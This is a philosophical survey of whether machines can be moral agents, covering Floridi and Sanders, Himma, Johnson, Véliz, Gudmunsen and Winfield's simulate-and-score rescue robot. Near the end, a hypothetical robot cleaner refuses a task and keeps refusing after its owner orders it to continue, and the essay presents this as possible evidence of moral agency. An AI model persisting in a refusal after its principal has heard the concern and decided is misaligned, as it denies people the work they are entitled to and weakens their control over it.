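At the final level, the observer can see inside the matchboxes and read the operating instructions. The rule that seemed to change now appears as a changing number of beads, which the operator updates by following fixed instructions. Menace is no longer adaptable, so it isn't an agent at this level either.

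The general principle is that a program is not adaptive if an observer can see that its transition rule follows from its state. When they define adaptability, though, Floridi and Sanders say it may follow from the other two criteria if a system's visible state includes its transition rules, which fits awkwardly with this principle. A program that rewrites its own rules fits their remark, but we could also describe it as a fixed procedure working on stored data, like the matchboxes. Floridi and Sanders don't clearly separate the two cases. They do accept that learning software looks adaptive to its users and merely rule-following to anyone who can read its code.

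### From agent to moral agent

Floridi and Sanders call an action morally qualifiable if and only if it can cause moral good or evil, and they define a moral agent as an agent capable of such an action. This definition doesn't settle whether we should judge an action by its outcome or by the intention behind it.

To show how their definition works, Floridi and Sanders imagine watching a hospital through a security camera. Two agents, H and W, each record information about a patient, adjust the temperature of the room and revise their procedures based on earlier treatments. H kills the patient, and W cures her. One is human and the other is artificial. If you can't tell which is which, they argue, you should accept that artificial agents can be moral agents.

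A critic might object that the camera does not record the difference that matters between H and W. Floridi and Sanders answer that we could add goals to the level of abstraction and still not tell the two apart, since machines also pursue goals. To the objection that moral agency requires mental states, they reply that observers have no guaranteed access to such states, which become relevant only when we ask who is responsible.

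Fossa notes that the definition leaves open who decides what counts as good or evil. Vishwanath and Slavkovik, in *Machine Ethics or AI Alignment?*, write that machine ethics still seems to apply this definition, but that it only shifts the question to what makes an action morally qualifiable. Causing good or evil is also an easy condition to meet, because almost any agent that deals with people can do them some good or harm. Floridi and Sanders argue, with what they admit is "a little contrivance", that even Menace could meet it. If a company sold a computer game with Menace as the opponent, and Menace kept losing, the game might fail in the market. In practice, then, whether a machine counts as a moral agent depends mostly on the three criteria for agency.

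### A threshold for good and evil

Floridi and Sanders use a threshold function to judge whether a moral agent is good or evil. The function takes the values of all the observables at the chosen level and returns another value, which people compare with a tolerance that they have agreed on beforehand. Write o(t) for the observables at time t, f for the function and ε for the tolerance. The agent is morally good if

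f(o(t)) ≤ ε at every time t,

and morally evil if any of its actions takes f above ε.

For a hospital thermostat that monitors patients as well as the air, f could be the distance between the patients' actual and desired well-being. For an email filter, f could be the percentage of messages that the filter missorts. Floridi and Sanders had earlier judged a filter's action bad if it missorted any message, but they consider a fixed percentage more realistic for a program that keeps learning. For Menace, the relevant number is how many games it needs before it stops losing.

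The formula is less objective than it looks, because humans set the tolerance by ethical judgement, as Floridi and Sanders acknowledge, and also have to decide what to measure. A filter with a tolerance of 1 per cent would count as good if it lost five messages in a thousand, even if one of the five was an instruction to come to hospital immediately.

Requiring good conduct at every moment also means that a filter counts as evil if it missorts its first message, because its error rate is then 100 per cent. The Menace example avoids this problem by allowing a learning period, and the filter would need one too. Calling a person evil after one violation is also harsh, although Floridi and Sanders don't expect to measure human morality this way. They think thresholds for moral agents in general are only partly quantifiable and usually depend on some form of consensus.

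### Accountability without responsibility

For Floridi and Sanders, an agent is morally accountable for something if the agent is its source and that thing is morally qualifiable. To be morally responsible as well, the agent must have the right intentional states, and praise and blame are appropriate only when it is responsible. They concede that blaming a piece of software would be ridiculous.

Floridi and Sanders give examples of accountability without responsibility. A search-and-rescue dog can save somebody's life, but for the dog the search is a game. Parents tell small children that they have done something wrong long before the children are responsible for their actions. Oedipus tries not to kill his father and doesn't mean to marry his mother, but he does both, which makes him the source of the evil without being responsible for it.

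Floridi and Sanders use "accountable" for something weaker than "responsible", which is risky because other writers use the word differently. Himma uses it for agents whose behaviour is subject to moral standards, and Brey describes accountability as a type of responsibility that also assumes shared standards in a community. Bertolini and Episcopo (2022), in *Robots and AI as Legal Subjects?*, write that Floridi and Sanders equate moral responsibility with the ability to cause moral effects, but Floridi and Sanders deny this. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) correctly reports that they would make AI systems accountable, but then calls this a "strong claim about moral responsibility".

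Floridi and Sanders have a practical reason for separating the two. Software is often written by large teams whose managers also make important decisions. The teams use components of uncertain origin, rely on other people's testing and sometimes generate code with other programs. The software may then change through learning. Floridi and Sanders conclude that we can't always find a human who is accountable for what software does. They argue that if we accept that a machine can be the source of an evil, we can stop insisting on finding a guilty individual and deal with the machine.

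*Artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies* recommends the opposite, which is to trace every rule back until the chain reaches humans. Floridi and Sanders never transfer responsibility to the machine either, so the two positions are closer than they seem. They differ on whether a responsible human can always be found.

Floridi and Sanders describe three ways to censure a machine, modelled on how societies treat human offenders. Mild social censure corresponds to monitoring and modifying the program, isolation to disconnecting it from other systems, and capital punishment to deleting it without a backup. Antivirus programs already offer similar options for infected files, including repair, quarantine and deletion. Floridi and Sanders suggest it may be time to consider agencies for policing artificial agents.

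Bertolini and Episcopo object that it is useless to hold a machine responsible if it does not fear the sanction, because the law then fails to induce the desired behaviour. This is a good objection to punishing machines, but Floridi and Sanders don't rely on fear. They compare re-engineering a harmful program to raising the banks of a river to prevent a flood, so their "censure" is much closer to maintenance than to punishment. However, censure such as deleting a program doesn't compensate the victim, and Bertolini and Episcopo list compensation among the purposes of civil liability.

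### Who chooses the level?

If agency depends on the level of abstraction, a company could apparently turn its software into an agent by keeping the code secret. Floridi and Sanders come close to accepting this. They say that a level that hides the code is appropriate for modern software because most users, unlike users of early software, can't inspect the code.

Floridi and Sanders (2004) address relativism in *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction*, their general account of the method. They deny that all levels of abstraction are equally good. We can rank levels by how informative and coherent their descriptions are, how much they explain and how well they fit the data. Ranking levels still requires a purpose, and a user who wants to know what deleted her email has a different purpose from a court that wants to know who should have prevented the deletion.

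Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, use the same method to reach a different conclusion. They compare the user's view with the designer's and imagine an artificial agent controlled by a table. The designer can see whether the agent can modify its table. If it can't, they argue, the designer can distinguish it from a human, so it is not a moral agent and the designer is fully responsible for its behaviour. In their view, the designer would keep strong moral responsibility even if the agent could rewrite the whole table and met Floridi and Sanders's conditions.

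Floridi and Sanders's best reply starts from their requirement that the right level must allow humans to count as moral agents. They report that philosophers disagree about whether scientists could one day describe a person as completely as we can describe Menace. If this is possible, a person's learning might also turn out to be fixed rules updating a state. She would then not be adaptable at that level either, and because nobody would count as an agent there, the level could not be used to decide who is a moral agent.

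This is a reason to set the code aside regardless of what a manufacturer chooses to hide. It doesn't affect the claim by Grodzinsky and colleagues that designers stay responsible, which is compatible with calling the machine accountable.

### Does the definition admit too much?

Floridi and Sanders say that most entities are not agents at any level, and they consider it absurd to discuss the moral accountability of a magnetic strip that holds a knife to a kitchen wall. Brey reports that some other philosophers count even a speed bump as a moral agent because it enforces a rule against driving too fast. A speed bump would fail Floridi and Sanders's test of adaptability because it never learns.

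But their definition does include email filters, companies and dogs. It may even include SmartPaint, a paint that changes its electrical properties when vibrations threaten to fracture the structure underneath. They say SmartPaint is an agent if we observe the vibrations and the electrical changes but not the mechanism that connects them. Since a warning about a cracking bridge can save lives, the paint would presumably be a moral agent too.

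In *From AI to Octopi and Back*, Figà-Talamanca offers octopus tentacles as a counterexample. He argues that they meet all three criteria, but that we can't attribute agency to them because we can meaningfully interpret their behaviour only in a limited way. Floridi and Sanders could accept that a tentacle is an agent at some level. They already accept that a company is an agent, although it consists partly of other agents. But "agent" would then be a weaker guide to whom or what we should deal with after something goes wrong.

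Bertolini and Episcopo ask why anyone should define moral agency as producing moral effects when moral and legal traditions also require intention and awareness. Floridi and Sanders would point to cases in which software does serious harm and no human is clearly at fault. In Brey's test for this kind of dispute, a concept is useful if it highlights important aspects of a thing without obscuring others. He thinks calling artefacts moral agents obscures how they differ from humans, and he prefers "moral factor" for any component of a network that has moral implications.

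Floridi and Sanders reserve responsibility for agents with the right intentional states, so readers have to remember that "moral agent" in their sense does not imply responsibility. Bertolini and Episcopo show that even specialists can miss this. The term "moral factor" would avoid the confusion, but it covers bridges and knives as well as learning machines, so it doesn't separate things that meet the three criteria from things that don't.

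Floridi has continued to separate agency from mind. Moritz College of Law's *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, which announces one of his lectures, describes AI as a new kind of agency that solves problems and has significant consequences without understanding or intention.

### When a machine stops learning

Developers often train a system and then fix its rules before release. If its interactions can no longer change those rules, the system is not adaptable, so it stops being an agent, and therefore a moral agent, even if it behaves exactly as it did before. If it then harms somebody, it isn't accountable in Floridi and Sanders's sense, although it is as much the cause of the harm as it would have been if it could still learn.

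Even a machine that keeps learning can run into this problem. Someone who starts watching the tournament after Menace has learned never to lose may see no improvement in its results and have no evidence that it adapts, so Menace would seem to have lost its agency because it became good at the game.

One possible answer is to observe the system for longer. A spectator who has watched Menace from its first game knows that it learned. If a company updates its released machines every few months using records collected from them, somebody who watches for a year will see the machines' rules change with experience. But the company does much of the adapting, so it may be more accurate to describe the company and its machines together as the agent. Floridi and Sanders allow this, since they count organisations as agents.

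Floridi and Sanders could also accept that the machine is no longer an agent and look for the source of the harm among the people who fixed its rules. That would agree with Grodzinsky and colleagues, who hold the designer fully responsible when an agent can't modify its table. This is a sensible way to assign responsibility, but then accountability can't simply mean causing good or evil, because a fixed program can cause plenty of both.

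### The floor cleaner with learning on and off

Suppose the robot floor cleaner starts its rounds without a command and changes its routes as it learns where people usually are. Its owner can't read its software, but over several weeks she sees it react to furniture and people, start work without any stimulus she can observe, and gradually change its routes. At her level, it is an agent. It is also a moral agent because it could push a toddler down the stairs.

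With learning switched off, it still reacts and still starts by itself, but nothing that happens in the house changes its rules, so it is not an agent at any of the levels below.

| Observer | Learning on | Learning off |
|---|---|---|
| A visitor who watches one short cleaning round | Not an agent, because the visitor can't see it adapt | Not an agent |
| The owner, who watches for several weeks | A moral agent | Not an agent |
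| An engineer who can read the code and all the stored data | Not an agent, because its learning is a fixed procedure for updating data | Not an agent |

A suitable threshold function for the owner might count how often the learning cleaner moves while somebody is within a metre of the stair edge, with a tolerance of zero. The cleaner is morally good while the count stays at zero and evil after a single violation. If it pushes the toddler, it is accountable for the fall, and the owner could have it modified, disconnected or wiped. If the same thing happens with learning off, she can still have it repaired, but Floridi and Sanders would not call it accountable. They would not hold the cleaner responsible in either case, because it lacks the intentional states that responsibility requires.

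## Moral agency defined by consciousness, intention and free choice

Floridi and Sanders require intentional states for responsibility but not for moral agency. But many philosophers argue that a being is a moral agent only if others could rightly praise or blame it for what it does, so a moral agent must have whatever mental capacities praise and blame presuppose. Behdadi and Munthe (2020), in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, call this the standard view and list its conditions as rationality, free will or autonomy, and phenomenal consciousness. A being is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be that being, as there is something it is like to have a toothache.

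### Himma's definition

Kenneth Himma's 2009 paper contains an exact version of the standard view, which Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, quote in their survey of ethical machines. An agent, on this definition, is anything that "can instantiate intentional mental states capable of performing actions". A moral agent is an agent that also has the capacities for:

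1. making free choices;
2. deliberating about what it ought to do;
3. understanding moral rules and applying them correctly in paradigm cases.

According to Himma, an agent must at least be the direct cause of its own behaviour to choose freely. If somebody kicks the floor cleaner across the landing, the cleaner has not chosen to move. If its own motor turns it towards the stairs, it meets this minimum, but that alone doesn't show that it chose freely.

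Himma divides the knowledge of right and wrong into four abilities. An agent must have moral concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible". It must grasp basic principles, for example that it is wrong to harm people intentionally unless they have done something to warrant it. It must notice which facts make a principle relevant. A cleaner, for example, would have to notice a toddler on the top step, but not the colour of the carpet. Finally, it must apply a rule correctly to the standard cases that give the rule its meaning. Himma's example is knowing that the rule against murder forbids setting fire to a person. This last requirement is modest, since someone can meet it without knowing what to think about a hard case such as euthanasia.

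Himma takes his account of moral agency from standard reference works, including the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which describes moral agents as those expected to meet the demands of morality. According to the encyclopedia, however, philosophers interpret this requirement differently. On the weakest interpretation, an agent only has to be able to conform to some of morality's external requirements, even if it obeys purely from fear of punishment. On the strongest, Kant's, it must be able to rise above its feelings and act for the sake of the moral law. Himma's definition is much closer to the strongest interpretation, so a critic can reject it without misunderstanding the term.

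### From blame to consciousness

None of Himma's conditions mentions consciousness, but he argues that all of them presuppose it. *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility* (Coeckelbergh, 2009) summarises a draft of Himma's paper in which he argues, for instance, that free choice requires the capacity for conscious deliberation. This is hard to establish without assuming the conclusion. A chess program compares possible moves and selects one, and anyone who denies that this is deliberation because the program isn't conscious is assuming that deliberation has to be conscious.

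Himma's other line of argument starts from accountability:

1. A moral agent is accountable for its behaviour.
2. If an agent is accountable, it can make sense to praise, reward, censure or punish it.
3. These responses only make sense towards a being that can experience states such as pride and shame.
4. Only a conscious being can experience anything.
5. A moral agent must therefore be conscious.

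The third step needs the most support, because anyone who accepts Himma's concept of moral agency will accept the first two, and the fourth is close to a definition. The third is most plausible for punishment, since locking a robot in a cupboard doesn't punish it if it doesn't mind being there.

It is less plausible for blame. We blame slave traders who died two centuries ago, although they can no longer feel shame, so blame can make sense even when it has no effect on the person blamed. Himma can reply that the traders were conscious when they acted, but he then needs to explain why that matters, and he can't do so by appealing to what blame makes people feel. He would have to return to the claim that choosing or understanding requires consciousness.

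Critics can also accept the third step and reject the first, as Floridi and Sanders in effect do when they allow moral agents that nobody should blame. Behdadi and Munthe say that some authors, including Himma, consider consciousness necessary for responsibility but not for moral agency. Himma's abstract contradicts their reading of him, because he makes accountability part of the concept of moral agency.

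### The argument from other minds

A familiar reply is that we can't observe consciousness in other people either. Seeing someone wince doesn't let us feel their pain. If we recognise one another as moral agents without checking for consciousness, it is hard to see why we should require that check for machines. In a passage that Coeckelbergh quotes, Himma acknowledges that philosophers have not yet found a way to justify our belief that other humans are conscious.

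Coeckelbergh concludes that we should attend to how an agent appears to us instead of looking for real mental states. A court has no access to a defendant's mind, so it judges whether he acted freely by reconstructing the events, considering how he behaved and imagining being in his position. Coeckelbergh thinks we can treat robots in a similar way and ascribe "virtual" moral agency and responsibility to them to the extent that they appear human. But he thinks virtual responsibility should lead only to virtual blame and punishment, so his proposal doesn't make a robot accountable in Himma's sense.

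Behdadi and Munthe describe a proposal by Johansson that keeps Himma's definition but changes the evidence we demand for applying it. On this view, moral agency may well require mental states, perhaps even consciousness, but we should treat anything that shows the usual outward signs of these states as if it had them.

Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Leeds, argues that consciousness can't be a condition of moral agency, because people competently judge who is a moral agent without knowing who is conscious. He calls this the "Epistemic Challenge" and considers two objections to it. The first is that we do know, or can reasonably believe, that other humans are conscious. The second is that a concept can have conditions that are very difficult to verify. For example, people could identify gold by its colour and weight long before anyone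 knew about atomic numbers, but a metal with the wrong atomic number was never gold.

Gudmunsen responds by restricting the challenge to non-humans. Even if we know that other people are conscious, we don't know this about many animals, and he draws on arguments that there may be no determinate answer. This avoids the first objection but makes the appeal to competent judgement less secure. We have a lot of practice deciding which humans are moral agents but no comparable practice with machines, and people disagree about animals.

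The comparison with other people also leaves out some of our evidence that they are conscious. They behave as we do, but they also have similar brains and bodies and the same evolutionary history. A machine may share only the behaviour, and its builders may have copied that from us deliberately. The argument from other minds shows that we can't demand proof of consciousness from a machine, but not that the evidence for consciousness is as good in a machine as in a neighbour, or that consciousness is irrelevant to moral agency.

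### Johnson's moral entities

Deborah Johnson, who works on the relations between science, technology and society, puts more weight on intention. Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, sets out five conditions that contemporary theories of action typically place on behaviour open to moral evaluation:

1. The agent has an internal state that consists of mental states such as beliefs and desires, and one of these is an intending to act.
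2. The agent does something outwardly, such as moving its body.
3. The internal state causes the outward behaviour.
4. The behaviour has an effect.
5. The effect is on a moral patient, whom it can help or harm.

According to Johnson, computers can easily meet the last four of her conditions. If the floor cleaner's program sends it forward and it knocks a toddler down the stairs, a state inside the machine has caused an outward movement that harmed a moral patient. But the cleaner fails the first condition. Johnson denies that computers have mental states, and adds that even if we called their states mental, none would be an intending to act that arises from the agent's freedom.

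Johnson explains the role of intending with an example of two men, John and Jack, who have the same beliefs and desires about a woman called Mary. Both think she is about to do something terrible and want to stop her, and each has a gun within reach, but only John shoots her. They differ in that John formed an intending to act, and Johnson says he did so freely. She admits that this freedom is somewhat mysterious but thinks morality makes no sense without it.

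One could object that some computers are also free in this way, because their behaviour isn't fully determined. Programs that learn can behave in ways that their programmers neither foresaw nor understand. Johnson replies that we can't know whether this unpredictability resembles human freedom in the respect that matters. That is a fair reply to the claim that computers are free, but it doesn't support her conclusion that computers "are not and can never be" independent moral agents, because a computer's freedom might still be like ours.

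Her other argument, which doesn't depend on freedom, is that computers have intentionality, meaning that they are poised to respond to certain inputs with certain outputs. Designers give computers this intentionality, and users activate it. Her simple case is a landmine that kills a child who steps on it many years after a war. Nobody was operating the mine, and neither the designer nor the soldiers who laid it meant to kill that child. But their intentions explain why the mine was in the field and why it exploded under a child's weight. Johnson argues that it would be a mistake to classify the explosion with lightning strikes, because a mine, unlike a natural object, has a designer.

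A computer is therefore a moral *entity*. It never acts alone, but what it is built to do matters morally, so we should evaluate it along with the people who designed and used it. Johnson applies this view to a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, infects them with a worm and learns better methods as it goes. Over time, its designer and user may no longer know exactly how it works. She thinks this only means they took a risk, because the program still learns in the way its designer programmed.

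Johnson also responds to Floridi and Sanders, who let us choose a level of abstraction that suits our purpose. She argues that levels which separate a machine's behaviour from its designers and users are not relevant to whether it is a moral agent. On her account, an owner who has watched her robot cleaner for weeks but knows nothing about its manufacturer lacks facts needed to judge whether it is a moral agent.

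### Can a machine have intentions of its own?

Functionalists about intention deny that Johnson's first condition excludes machines. They identify an intention by what it does. A state is an intention if it represents a goal, guides the choice of means and persists until the goal is reached or abandoned, whatever the system is made of. Gudmunsen defends such a view using theories of collective agency. A company can intend to close a factory, although it has no brain. The common philosophical explanation is that the company has functional states that others can suitably interpret as intentions. Gudmunsen argues that many artificial agents already have states of this kind.

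The fact that humans make computers is also a weak reason to deny that computers have their own intentions. Johnson writes that future computers, however independent, will be the direct or indirect products of human behaviour, institutions and decisions. The same is true of children. Parents decide to have them, schools shape their beliefs, and advertisers influence what they want, but we still think most of them eventually act on their own intentions.

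Functionalism doesn't settle whether the machine is free to form a different intention. Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, accepts that machines may choose their actions, but argues that their designers have determined the beliefs and desires behind those choices. He thinks this excuses the machines from responsibility. The comparison with children doesn't fully answer him, because nobody determines a child's desires as completely as a manufacturer can determine a cleaning machine's. But it does turn the dispute into one about how much control the makers had, which can vary from machine to machine.

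### Véliz's moral zombies

Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, bases her argument on feeling. In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a human and behaves exactly like one, but has no experiences. In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) imagines creatures that act as we do when we help or betray one another, but never feel guilt, empathy or pain. She considers current algorithms similar to these moral zombies in a limited way, because they make some of the decisions people make, such as whom to hire, without feeling anything.

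Véliz concludes that we can't coherently imagine a moral zombie as a moral agent. We can easily imagine one doing good and harm, but that isn't enough for moral agency, since a hurricane also does harm. Moral agents have to respond to moral reasons, so they must understand what makes something a reason. Véliz thinks that understanding what it means to inflict pain requires having felt pain, though not necessarily the same pain. People who have never given birth, for example, can sympathise with a woman in labour. A moral zombie has never felt anything, so it has no basis for understanding why pain matters.

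Suppose a robot sees someone struggling with heavy shopping and offers to carry it. In Véliz's view, the person's aching arms trigger an instruction but don't give the robot a reason to help. The robot might store a list of "values" with numerical weights, but it wouldn't value anything on the list. Véliz follows David Hume, who held that beliefs can't move us to act morally without sentiments.

Véliz requires sentience, which she defines as at least the capacity to experience pleasure and pain. This is more specific than Himma's requirement of consciousness, since a being could conceivably be conscious and feel neither. Her argument also removes a category from Moor's list. If a machine can't identify ethical problems and respond to them adequately without sentience, then no explicit ethical agents fall short of being full ones, and those were the agents Moor recommended as a target for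 research.

Véliz anticipates the objection that machines lack moral agency only because they aren't yet intelligent enough. She replies that psychopaths may be highly intelligent but lack remorse and sympathy and, in her view, can't appreciate morality. This is good evidence that moral agency takes more than intelligence, but weaker evidence that it requires sentience, because psychopaths feel pleasure and pain. If they do fail to understand morality, they must lack something more specific, such as concern for other people.

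Some of her evidence about machines is also out of date. She writes that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons, and her examples include chess programs, spam filters and programs that find customers for low-quality colleges. People can now get a language model to change its answer by giving it an argument. Véliz could reply that an argument is merely another input to such a system, but she would then be relying on the claim about feeling rather than on how the system behaves.

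### Responding to reasons without feeling

Semler (2025) gives the most direct reply to Véliz in *Moral Agency Without Consciousness*, arguing that moral understanding doesn't require experience. According to a summary by the research group MINT Lab, she holds that moral agency involves four core capacities: action, possession of moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons and moral understanding. She argues that an entity could have all four without being conscious. This is a more serious challenge than Floridi and Sanders's, because Semler accepts demanding conditions for moral agency and denies only that consciousness is one of them.

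A nurse who has never had kidney stones can know how much they hurt, what relieves the pain, why a patient might lie about it and why it would be wrong to withhold treatment. If a machine knew all of this, applied it to unfamiliar patients and corrected itself when somebody pointed out a consideration it had missed, a functionalist would say that it understood. Véliz would say that the nurse has felt other pains and the machine has felt none. The functionalist can reply that if feeling pain would not enable the machine to do anything more, it is unclear why understanding depends on it.

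Véliz answers that the machine would eventually make mistakes. A programmer might tell a robot not to make people cry, as a substitute for not making them suffer. The robot would then refuse to vaccinate children. The programmer could add an exception for vaccinations, but there would always be another case that nobody had foreseen. This is a serious difficulty for machines that follow lists of rules. But Véliz's answer is a prediction about behaviour, so a machine that handled new cases as well as thoughtful people do would be evidence against it.

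Semler's argument leaves Himma's point about punishment unanswered. A machine could understand that it had done wrong and still be incapable of suffering for it. Whether it would be accountable depends on whether accountability requires that we can punish the wrongdoer, or only that the wrongdoer can recognise the wrong and answer for it.

Gudmunsen offers the fullest defence of artificial moral agents in this dispute. He argues that a moral agent must be intentional, respond adequately to moral reasons and be autonomous, but need not be conscious. Unlike Floridi and Sanders, he includes responsibility in the definition. An agent is responsible for an action if it is aware of the relevant consequences and in control of what it does.

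He thinks no existing machine meets these conditions, because machines normally can't respond to moral reasons and be autonomous at the same time. He describes a possible machine that responds to moral reasons, but argues that it isn't responsible because it relies on moral deference. It takes its moral judgements from others, much as a tourist might follow local customs without knowing their point. More generally, he argues that a designed system isn't autonomous if its designers have determined what it values, although he allows that some special kinds of design might avoid this.

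Gudmunsen's proposed solution is to let artificial agents evolve. Researchers in artificial life create populations of simple programs that reproduce with variations and compete in a simulated environment. He argues that agents that acquired their values this way could be autonomous because nobody would have chosen those values for them. He wants such agents because they might offer a non-human perspective that would help us find the biases in our own moral theories.

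Evolution might not produce agents that respond to *moral* reasons. It gave humans sympathy, but also cruelty and a preference for their own group. If the agents fall short, Gudmunsen makes the more cautious claim that they would probably respond to some moral reasons. Johnson would also ask who built the simulated environment. If a program that learns is still doing what its designer set it up to do, she could say the same of a population that evolves.

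### Present machines and possible machines

Himma, Johnson, Véliz and Gudmunsen all deny that the machines of their time are moral agents, but they disagree about whether any machine could ever be one.

| Author | Why present machines fail | Could any machine succeed? |
|---|---|---|
| Himma | They don't appear to be conscious | Yes, if a machine could be conscious and had the other capacities |
| Johnson | They have no mental states and no free intending to act | Never, as an independent agent |
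| Véliz | There is not enough evidence that they feel anything | Not ruled out, but it would probably need a body similar to ours |
| Gudmunsen | They aren't both autonomous and responsive to moral reasons | Yes, and evolution is the most promising way |

Arguing that present machines aren't moral agents requires only a condition for moral agency and evidence that these machines don't meet it. Arguing that no machine could be a moral agent is much harder, because it requires a reason why nothing people build could ever meet the condition. Himma doesn't try to give one. According to Behdadi and Munthe, he thinks a machine could be conscious if it were sophisticated enough and similar enough to a human. But he sees free will as a practical obstacle, because he thinks engineers can't model it until philosophers know what it is.

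Véliz suggests that feeling may depend on having a body, possibly a biological one, whose heart races and whose skin forms goose bumps. But she admits she can't prove that algorithms, or even rocks, feel nothing. Johnson is the only one of the four who claims that artificial moral agency is impossible, and her case rests on the two arguments with the largest gaps: that a computer's freedom can't be like ours, and that whatever people design can't act independently of them.

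### The cleaner, and what could change the verdict

The floor cleaner is not a moral agent on any of these accounts, even in the elaborate version that simulates its possible movements and chooses the least harmful one. It may meet part of Himma's requirements by correctly applying a rule about toddlers in the standard case, but there is no evidence that it is conscious or chooses freely. Johnson would call it a moral entity and examine the manufacturer and the parents along with it. For Véliz, it stops at the stairs because of an instruction, not because a fall would hurt. For Gudmunsen, it has no values except those its designers gave it.

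More trials with a doll at the top of the stairs wouldn't change Himma's verdict, even if the cleaner stopped every time. He would need evidence that the cleaner is conscious, and there is no agreed test for consciousness in a machine. Johnson's verdict is even harder to change, because she could attribute anything the cleaner did to the people who built it and switched it on. It is therefore difficult to name an observation she would have to accept as evidence against her view.

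More evidence could bear on Véliz's view. She says that present algorithms can't assess the purpose people made them for, and that a killer robot can't become a pacifist. Suppose the cleaner refused to clean the landing while children were in the house, explained why, and kept refusing when its owner ordered it to continue, although nobody had trained it to do anything like this. That would undermine her claim that machines can't question their goals, but it wouldn't show that the cleaner felt anything, so she could still deny that it was a moral agent.

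Gudmunsen would give the same refusal more weight, especially if the cleaner responded equally well to other considerations it had never met before. But he would also need to know how it came to care about children. Two cleaners could refuse in the same words, one because its manufacturer had given it that concern and the other because the concern had evolved without anyone choosing it. An observer would need the records of how each was made to tell them apart.

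## A robot built to a specification and called ethical

*Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes an early attempt to build an ethical robot, a small wheeled machine that keeps other robots from falling into a hole. Winfield, Blum and Liu present it as a step towards robots that are "ethical, as well as safe". They explain in detail how they set its priorities, and the method is simple enough to follow step by step, so we can see what they put into the robot before deciding what to call it.

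### Simulate, score, choose

The robot, called A after Asimov, had to cross a 220 by 180 centimetre arena to reach a goal. The arena contained a virtual hole, a 60-centimetre square. A second robot, H, stood in for a human. H could steer around obstacles but couldn't detect the hole.

A relied on what Winfield and colleagues call a consequence engine, a simulation of itself and its surroundings. Twice a second, the engine went through the same steps:

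1. It took the current position and heading of both robots from a tracking system.
2. It simulated about 30 possible next moves, each for ten seconds ahead, and predicted what would happen to A and to H.
3. It scored the danger of each outcome, once for A and once for H.
4. It ranked the moves by a rule that put H's safety before A's, and passed the ranking to A's ordinary controller.

Winfield and colleagues explain the scoring with a simplified case in which A has only four moves. A score of 0 means safe and 10 means fatal.

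| A's move | Danger to A | Danger to H | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | A is safe, H falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | A and H collide at low speed |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | A is safe, H falls in |

If H is equally safe whatever A does, the rule selects the moves that are safe for A. Otherwise it selects the move that leaves H least unsafe. Here that move is the collision, although A could avoid all danger to itself by standing still. Winfield and colleagues point out that the rule resembles Asimov's First Law, including the part about not allowing harm through inaction.

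In the arena, they computed the scores from two mathematical "pulls" on A, one towards its goal and a stronger one towards a robot in imminent danger. A's concern for others therefore came partly from this difference in strength.

A's success also depended heavily on the setting. The experimenters gave A the hole's location, an external laptop ran the simulation, and A's predictions relied on the assumption that H would continue in a straight line. A saved H by driving into its path, which triggered H's own obstacle avoidance, but a person looking at a phone might not swerve. The experiment is good evidence that a simple robot can run this loop in real time, but not that it could recognise a danger in somebody's home.

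### One robot in danger, then two

On its own, A always avoided the hole. When H headed for the hole, A always intercepted it. Winfield and colleagues don't report how many runs these results cover, so we can't tell how high A's failure rate could be.

They then added a third robot, H2, which headed for the hole at the same time as H. The lead researcher gives the results of 33 runs in *On internal models part 2 ethical robot* (Winfield, 2014). A rescued one robot in 16 runs, both in 3 and neither in 14. It therefore failed completely in 42 per cent of runs, even though it had time to save one robot.

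A failed because its program had no rule for preferring H or H2 and didn't store its previous choice. It would start towards one robot, recalculate half a second later, and turn towards the other. While A went back and forth, which Winfield calls dithering, both robots reached the hole. The successes came from chance differences in where and when the robots started. Because of these, the engine sometimes detected danger to one robot slightly earlier, and A got far enough towards it to complete the rescue.

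Later tests with humanoid Nao robots, about 60 centimetres tall, produced the same behaviour. Winfield (2018), in *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind*, reports five trials with two robots in danger. In three of the trials, the rescuer set off towards one robot and then switched to the other. Winfield describes the rescuer as "pathologically indecisive".

Making the robot stick to its first decision would probably have saved one robot in most of the 14 failures. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2015) reject this remedy as "just as bad" in *Ethics for Autonomous Robots*, which seems too harsh for this experiment. It would be a poor policy if circumstances changed, for instance if the first robot stopped by itself while the second kept going. They also declined to program a rule for choosing between H and H2, because they thought ethicists should decide on one. A coin toss would have favoured neither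 robot, though whether to choose at random is also an ethical question.

The failures also show a gap in the rule, which governs each half-second choice separately. A could follow it at every step and still let both robots fall. Nobody had written a requirement for the whole run, such as "if there is time to save one robot, save at least one", so a tester who checked only the individual choices might have found nothing wrong.

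### "An ethical zombie"

In the World Economic Forum's *How to build an ethical robot* (2016), Winfield explains that the robot behaves ethically because people programmed it to, not because it chooses to, and adds, "We call it an ethical zombie." His zombie is much simpler than Véliz's, since it does only one kind of good deed and has no choice about it. He told the magazine Elektor that the robot can be ethical without this choice. Johnson, who requires a moral agent to intend its actions freely, would say that the lack of choice rules out moral agency.

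Winfield nevertheless counts the robot among Moor's explicit ethical agents. In *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (Robohub, 2015), he also quotes the philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper, who makes a more limited claim. She says that any plausible moral theory gives consequences some weight, so the robot can take account of one kind of moral consideration, though it may not be able to choose the right action all things considered. Even this claim is generous, because A's program only compares predicted positions with the position of a hole. Its programmers chose a score of 10 to stand for a fatal outcome, but nothing in the program represents injury or the reason falling is bad.

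Critics say such robots are merely "safety plus" machines, which extend ordinary safety a little further. Winfield, Michael and colleagues, in *Machine Ethics*, reply with the example of a child about to walk into a hole in the pavement. Stopping her keeps her safe, but it is also a moral act because of the intention behind it. They accept that robots have no intentions, but argue that their designers do, and that an ethical robot is "an instantiation of those good intentions".

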